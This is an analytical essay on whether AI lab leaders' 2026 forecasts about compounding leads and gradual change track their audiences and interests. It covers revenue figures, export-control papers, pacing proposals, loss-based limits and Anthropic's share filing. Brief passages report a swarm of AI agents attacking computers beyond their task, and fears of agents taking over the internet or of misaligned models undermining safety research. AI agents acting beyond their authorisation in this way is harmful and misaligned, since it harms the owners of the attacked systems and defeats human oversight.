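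According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, combined revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The individual companies were not necessarily growing faster than before.

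For example, a hypothetical company starts with revenue of $90 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $10 million and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annual revenue of $100 billion by July. That is about 0.3% of US economic output, and much of it came from other countries. This is small for a technology that its makers compare to the Industrial Revolution. But if revenue grew tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion within a year, so its present size is little help in predicting its size in 2028.

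The evidence from 2026 supports two near-term gradualist forecasts. Altman predicted in early 2025 that people would mostly spend that year as they had spent the one before, and OpenAI expected in November 2025 that daily life would feel much the same for the next few years, a period that hasn't ended yet. Amodei's forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* starts with the arrival of powerful AI, and Hassabis's decade of change starts with AGI, so slow adoption of weaker systems before then can't confirm either.

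Adoption figures also don't show why companies are slow to use AI. A bank may not use it because its lawyers haven't approved the contract, or because the AI still makes too many mistakes. A better model may make little difference at first if lawyers are the obstacle, but it could spread quickly if mistakes are. The figures therefore don't settle whether, as Patel suspects, people use slow diffusion to excuse weak technology. The high rate of use among computing firms fits either explanation.

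The revenue figures weaken one objection to holding both claims, which is that slow adoption could leave a leading lab without enough money to extend its lead. In 2026, a minority of businesses and heavy users paid enough to make Anthropic's revenue grow about tenfold a year while most of the economy changed little. A lab can therefore afford more chips before the whole economy adopts its AI.

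## Audience and incentive, tested on the statements of 2026

If lab leaders tailor their claims to their interests, they will tend to forecast a lasting lead when speaking to investors, who want to own the winner, and to security officials, who fear that another country will win. They will tend to forecast gradual change when speaking to the public and regulators, because talk of a sudden break would alarm them.

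A leader who holds one consistent view should make both claims, about runaway leads and about gradual change, in the same document and to the same readers. A leader who changed their mind would make one claim in earlier statements and the other in later ones. A leader who is uncertain would hedge both claims to every audience.

A chief executive who posts an essay online has to write for investors, officials and customers at once, because anyone can read it. This makes it harder to tell how audience and incentive shaped the essay. Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck is a rare exception, because the company never published it. The main texts of 2026 are public, though several have an obvious main audience.

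### A longer lead over China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the fullest version of the compounding-lead claim. The company released the paper, which is about competition with China, in May and wrote it mainly for American policymakers. Anthropic argued that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find more efficient methods, which let it do more with the same chips. This feedback strengthens as AI models take over more of the research. A compute advantage therefore "compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead.

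Anthropic wanted the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cited an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet it put American models only "at least several months" ahead. Taken alone, these figures are evidence against a lead that compounds, since an advantage of 25 to 1 in chip production had produced a lead of months. Anthropic blamed leaks, writing that Chinese labs smuggle chips, rent others in foreign data centres, and use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, which they then imitate. If Anthropic is right, the lead depends on enforcement at least as much as on research.

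Like Amodei in January, Anthropic applied the mechanism only to countries, although it should also work between American labs with unequal numbers of chips. In the company's preferred future, a small number of labs, all American, share the lead. Anthropic also warned that a close race with China would push labs to release models without proper precautions. But the American labs are already in a close race with one another, and a longer lead over China would not end it.

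Anthropic qualified its claim, writing that the competition has no finish line and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and security services. Anthropic expected little delay for military uses, since a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years".

### Fast weapons and slow medicines

In June, Amodei made both kinds of claim to the same readers in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from World War II. He also warned that AI could overload the drug approval process, which typically takes seven to eight years in the United States and Europe.

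Soldiers of 1400 and 1944 are 544 years apart, so the comparison with swordsmen implies that three years of AI would match more than five centuries of progress, a speed-up of about 180 times. In 2024 Amodei expected AI to make biology roughly ten times as fast and was very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up. Both views can be right if weapons research meets far fewer delays than medicine. The comparison may also be meant only to show who would win, and for that even a tenfold speed-up would be enough. Over three years it would put the leader about thirty years ahead, and an army of 1914 would have had little chance against one of 1944.

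Amodei used each claim to support a different request. Because he argued that a lead matters so much, he wanted tighter limits on chip exports and an alliance of democracies that shares chips among its members. Because he argued that approval is slow, he wanted drug regulators to start accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments. For AI itself, he proposed a system like aircraft certification, in which outsiders would test the largest models and the government could block a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

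Each forecast supports a request, so a reader might suspect that the forecasts were made to serve the requests, but the requests may also simply follow from the forecasts. Either way, Amodei did not withhold one of the claims from the policymakers who heard the other.

### The September call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on labs on 12 September to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

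His proposal, which he called pacing, had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for the other labs.

Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman had used similar reasoning in 2023 when he preferred a slow takeoff to a late one.

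Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other leaders soon backed the idea. The "joint call" consisted of Amodei's essay and separate endorsements. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply, in which he agreed that pacing is needed and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also responded favourably. These statements are preferences and promises, so they cannot contradict a forecast. Like OpenAI's 2023 plan for coordination, they assume that several labs are near the front.

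In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also thinks that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, competitors who want the same people tend to adopt it. He admitted that this "race to the top" works better for a company in first place, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

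That admission fits poorly with a runaway lead. A leading lab whose progress also speeds up its rivals will find it hard to leave them behind, and if it succeeded, it would no longer compete with them for recruits. Amodei's theory of influence works best when there are several strong labs.

### Speed limits and ceilings

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a more specific way to hold the labs back. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wanted them to track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. For a text of *N* tokens, or short pieces of text, the loss is

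L = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*,

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities once loss on OpenAI's test text fell to between about 0.68 and 0.70. He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to pass an agreed milestone.

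There may be little time to agree on one. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A lab would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

The measure also has a technical flaw, which Davidmanheim pointed out on the day of the proposal (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 750 on the same page. If one lab splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, they would report losses of 0.75 and 0.50. Measuring loss per character would avoid this.

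Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is not affected by the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve science problems. A lab that had reached such a limit could presumably keep improving its models in that stage.

The two kinds of limit also favour different labs. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If both labs halve their speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present position, so the lead in calendar time doubles. If both must stop at the same ceiling, the leader waits there until the follower catches up.

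Amodei had proposed limits on the rate of progress, which protect a leader. In the month that Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, Pachocki proposed a ceiling, which helps a follower. So each man backed a limit that suited his company. This may be a coincidence, because the lead had changed so often that neither could know who would be ahead when a limit took effect.

Anthropic's remarks about compute are a clearer example of emphasis changing with purpose. In May, when it was asking for tighter limits on chip exports, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more compute. In December, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had dominated recent gains. The statements are compatible, because the earlier one covers more than a decade. But a legislator who had read only the May paper would have a different idea of what was driving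 progress in 2026 from someone who had read Kaplan.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. American law makes a company liable for misleading statements and omissions in such a filing, so its lawyers have good reason to list every way the business could fail. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

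Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company disclosed that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It also warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it must balance their financial interests against its public mission.

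In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", his phrase for recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In its 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic had promised investors a lead that others could not close. If Mowshowitz is right, it told them instead in the 2026 filing that it needed automated research to keep up. Pachocki had written much the same about OpenAI in September, in an essay for the general public.

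Two labs made the same claim to different audiences, and one lab changed what it told similar audiences over three years. Neither case fits a simple rule that labs tell investors about leads. Legal liability could have changed the incentive, since an optimistic forecast carries more risk in a public filing than in a private deck. But this defense of the rule also shows how easily one can adjust the incentive explanation to fit any result.

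Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company will accept the embedded evaluators but will limit the pace of its research only if the whole industry does. Amodei had written in September that limits on the rate of progress required coordination, so the filing did not reverse his position. Still, the essay probably led readers to expect more restraint than the filing did.

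Investors can also infer from Anthropic's spending that it expects rapid growth to continue, regardless of what its lawyers write. By Mowshowitz's count, it had committed roughly $800 billion to compute, about six times the $131 billion it had in cash. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.4-fold in a year, well below the tenfold growth of earlier years.

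### Fourteen statements

The table collects fourteen statements from all three labs. Nine are Anthropic's, including the only two written for investors, because its leaders have written the most on the subject. The selection favours long or widely quoted texts about leads or the pace of change, which probably makes the conflict look sharper than a random sample would.

| Date and speaker | Main audience | On a decisive or lasting lead | Forecast of gradual effects | Interest it could serve |
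|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, OpenAI | Public | An autocracy's decisive lead would be dangerous | None; prefers a slow takeoff | Trust in early releases |
| April 2023, Anthropic's deck | Investors | Nobody will catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026 | None in the quoted passages | Raising money |
| October 2024, Amodei | Public | Democracies may gain a durable advantage | Physical and human limits slow change | Goodwill towards AI |
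| January 2025, Amodei | Security policymakers | A temporary lead may become durable | None | Chip limits on Chinese rivals |
| June 2025, Altman | Public | None; hopes power will stay spread out | Daily life changes smoothly | Calm about fast research |
| June 2025, Hassabis | Magazine readers | A hard takeoff could open a chasm | Real-world effects may take a decade or more | Calm about a single winner |
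| January 2026, Amodei | Public | A runaway advantage is a risk | Effects on jobs lag behind AI's abilities | Chip limits on Chinese rivals |
| February 2026, Amodei | Podcast listeners | None; expects three or four companies | AI spreads fast, but with delays | Less fear of monopoly |
| May 2026, Anthropic | Security policymakers | Compute compounds into a durable lead | None; sees no finish line | Chip limits on Chinese rivals |
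| May 2026, Hassabis | Stanford audience | None; regrets the race | Change takes about a decade | Reputation for caution |
| June 2026, Amodei | Policymakers | A three-year lead could be decisive | Slow approval delays new drugs | Rules that suit Anthropic |
| September 2026, Pachocki | Public | A lab must automate to stay at the frontier | None; hopes for slowdowns | Justifying automation |
| September 2026, Amodei | Public, labs and governments | None; wants to keep the US lead | None; wants a slower pace | Slower rivals |
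| October 2026, Anthropic's filing | Investors | Anthropic must automate to keep up | None reported | Raising money, legal protection |

All five texts for investors and policymakers contain a claim about a lead, compared with five of the other nine. Only one of the five contains a forecast of gradual change, compared with six of the nine. The incentive explanation predicts this pattern. But for each kind of claim, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight even if audience made no difference.

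All five texts are also Anthropic's, so the comparison partly measures how Anthropic differs from the other labs. Among Anthropic's nine texts alone, chance would produce the same pattern one time in six. Moving one or two texts to another column would change these odds considerably, so the table is at best weak evidence that audience matters.

Four texts contain both kinds of claim, as the consistent-view explanation predicts. They are Amodei's essays of October 2024, January 2026 and June 2026, and Hassabis's WIRED interview.

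The last column is the least informative because every statement serves some interest, even opposing ones. If a calm forecast reassures regulators and an alarming one wins export controls, a lab leader's interest in making either forecast cannot show that it is insincere.

### The case against the speakers

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a strong version of the criticism because he accepted that Amodei believes what he writes. He objected to Amodei's priorities, arguing that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares and that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. For instance, the company wants the law to require tests it already runs, which would cost its competitors more than itself.

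Karpf also doubted the embedded evaluators. He argued that supervisors inside banks have some power because the government sends them and can impose fines, while evaluators who sit among Anthropic's employees for a fraction of the pay will eventually want to work there. Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, but the offer shows how this could happen.

Amodei's proposals can also seem modest compared with his warnings. In June he thought AI might reshape geopolitics even more than nuclear weapons had, yet he proposed regulating it like aircraft. In September he worried that AI agents might take over the internet within a year, but the only step he took on his own was to invite evaluators in. Someone who expected that danger might at least slow down first and negotiate later.

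Mowshowitz (2026) made a related objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence to set an example of safety, induces others to copy both the race and the example. He considered the example woefully inadequate, and so thought this a bad trade. He added that Amodei himself admits a lab can set an example from second place.

Another charge is that warnings advertise the product. A company that warns of AI strong enough to overturn the balance of power also tells customers and investors that it can build such AI. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay read partly as a "positioning statement". The Decoder noted that his June essay appeared in the same week as Claude Fable 5 and soon after Anthropic filed a draft for its share offering. His September essay came days after an employee resigned over safety, according to Slashdot's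 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times.

Safety rules can also protect established companies from competition. If the required tests cost $50 million a year, a lab with $100 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a company with $100 million would spend half. Amodei's proposal would exempt models below a compute threshold, which spares most small firms. But a newcomer would have to cross that threshold to reach the frontier, probably long before it earns as much as the leaders.

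### What the replies establish

A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. A firm that sells smoke alarms has an interest in warning about fires. That is a reason to give less weight to its word, but it doesn't make the fire brigade's records less reliable. Similarly, METR's measurements are relevant to Amodei's claim that AI research has accelerated, whatever he hopes to gain from making it.

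Amodei has an answer to the mismatch between warnings and proposals. He wrote in June that AI might soon need rules closer to those for nuclear materials, and that legislators should address present dangers first while preparing for larger ones. He thinks a pause is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A critic can reject that judgment, but it gives Amodei a reason for modest first steps that does not depend on profit.

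A statement is better evidence of sincerity if it harms the speaker's interests. Suppose a sincere leader would publish damaging information 60% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time. If the odds of sincerity were even beforehand, publication raises them to three to one. A statement that both leaders would make equally often leaves the odds unchanged.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing his loss data gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that this was a real disadvantage. Kaplan then accepted a similar disadvantage for Anthropic. These disclosures make it more likely that both men take pacing seriously, though each may also hope to shape a limit that suits his lab.

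Anthropic lost more when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm". This is evidence about the company's values, but someone can hold firm values and still slant a forecast. Amodei also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does this and sometimes doesn't.

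The charge that warnings are advertising is weaker when the warnings frighten the public. In June Amodei described a strong public backlash and growing hostility to data centres, which labs need. He rejected the industry's view that AI merely needed "better marketing". Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25%, which is an unusual thing to tell potential investors. Such warnings may impress some customers, but a company that only wanted to advertise could describe its product's power without them.

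Events that summer could plausibly explain Amodei's change of mind in September, since both of his reasons concerned them. The timing also fits a commercial motive, because Anthropic was by then preparing its share offering and, in Karpf's view, winning the race, so a slower pace would have helped it keep its position. The date alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Each lab in turn

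The case for an audience effect is strongest at Anthropic. Its leaders wrote most directly about compounding leads when they wanted export controls, and they applied that idea to countries far more readily than to companies. They stressed compute in a paper about chips, but algorithms in an article about pacing. This selective emphasis can mislead readers even if the statements don't contradict each other. Nearly every text still fits one consistent view, that a few American labs stay ahead of everyone else while the world outside adapts more slowly.

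Public statements cannot settle whether Anthropic's leaders privately expect to pull away from OpenAI and Google. If they did, they would have good reasons not to say so, since it could attract antitrust regulators and push rivals to race harder. A pitch deck and an internal forecast from the same month would be better evidence than public essays.

At OpenAI, the date explains the change in Altman's statements better than the audience does. In June 2025 he publicly described a smooth and manageable takeoff, but in February 2026 he told a public audience that the world was not prepared. By September he wanted to pace the frontier. His audience had hardly changed, while AI research had sped up. But the table has no OpenAI text for investors, so it can't show whether the company promises them a lasting lead.

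There is less evidence from Google DeepMind. Hassabis mentioned both the chasm and the slow decade in one answer to an interviewer and called the outcome unknown, which fits honest uncertainty better than a message tailored to an audience. Google's two accounts of its research in October and November were about different quantities. The lab has made few claims about a lead, but this is hard to interpret because Google can pay for chips out of its other businesses and has less need than its rivals to promise investors a lead.
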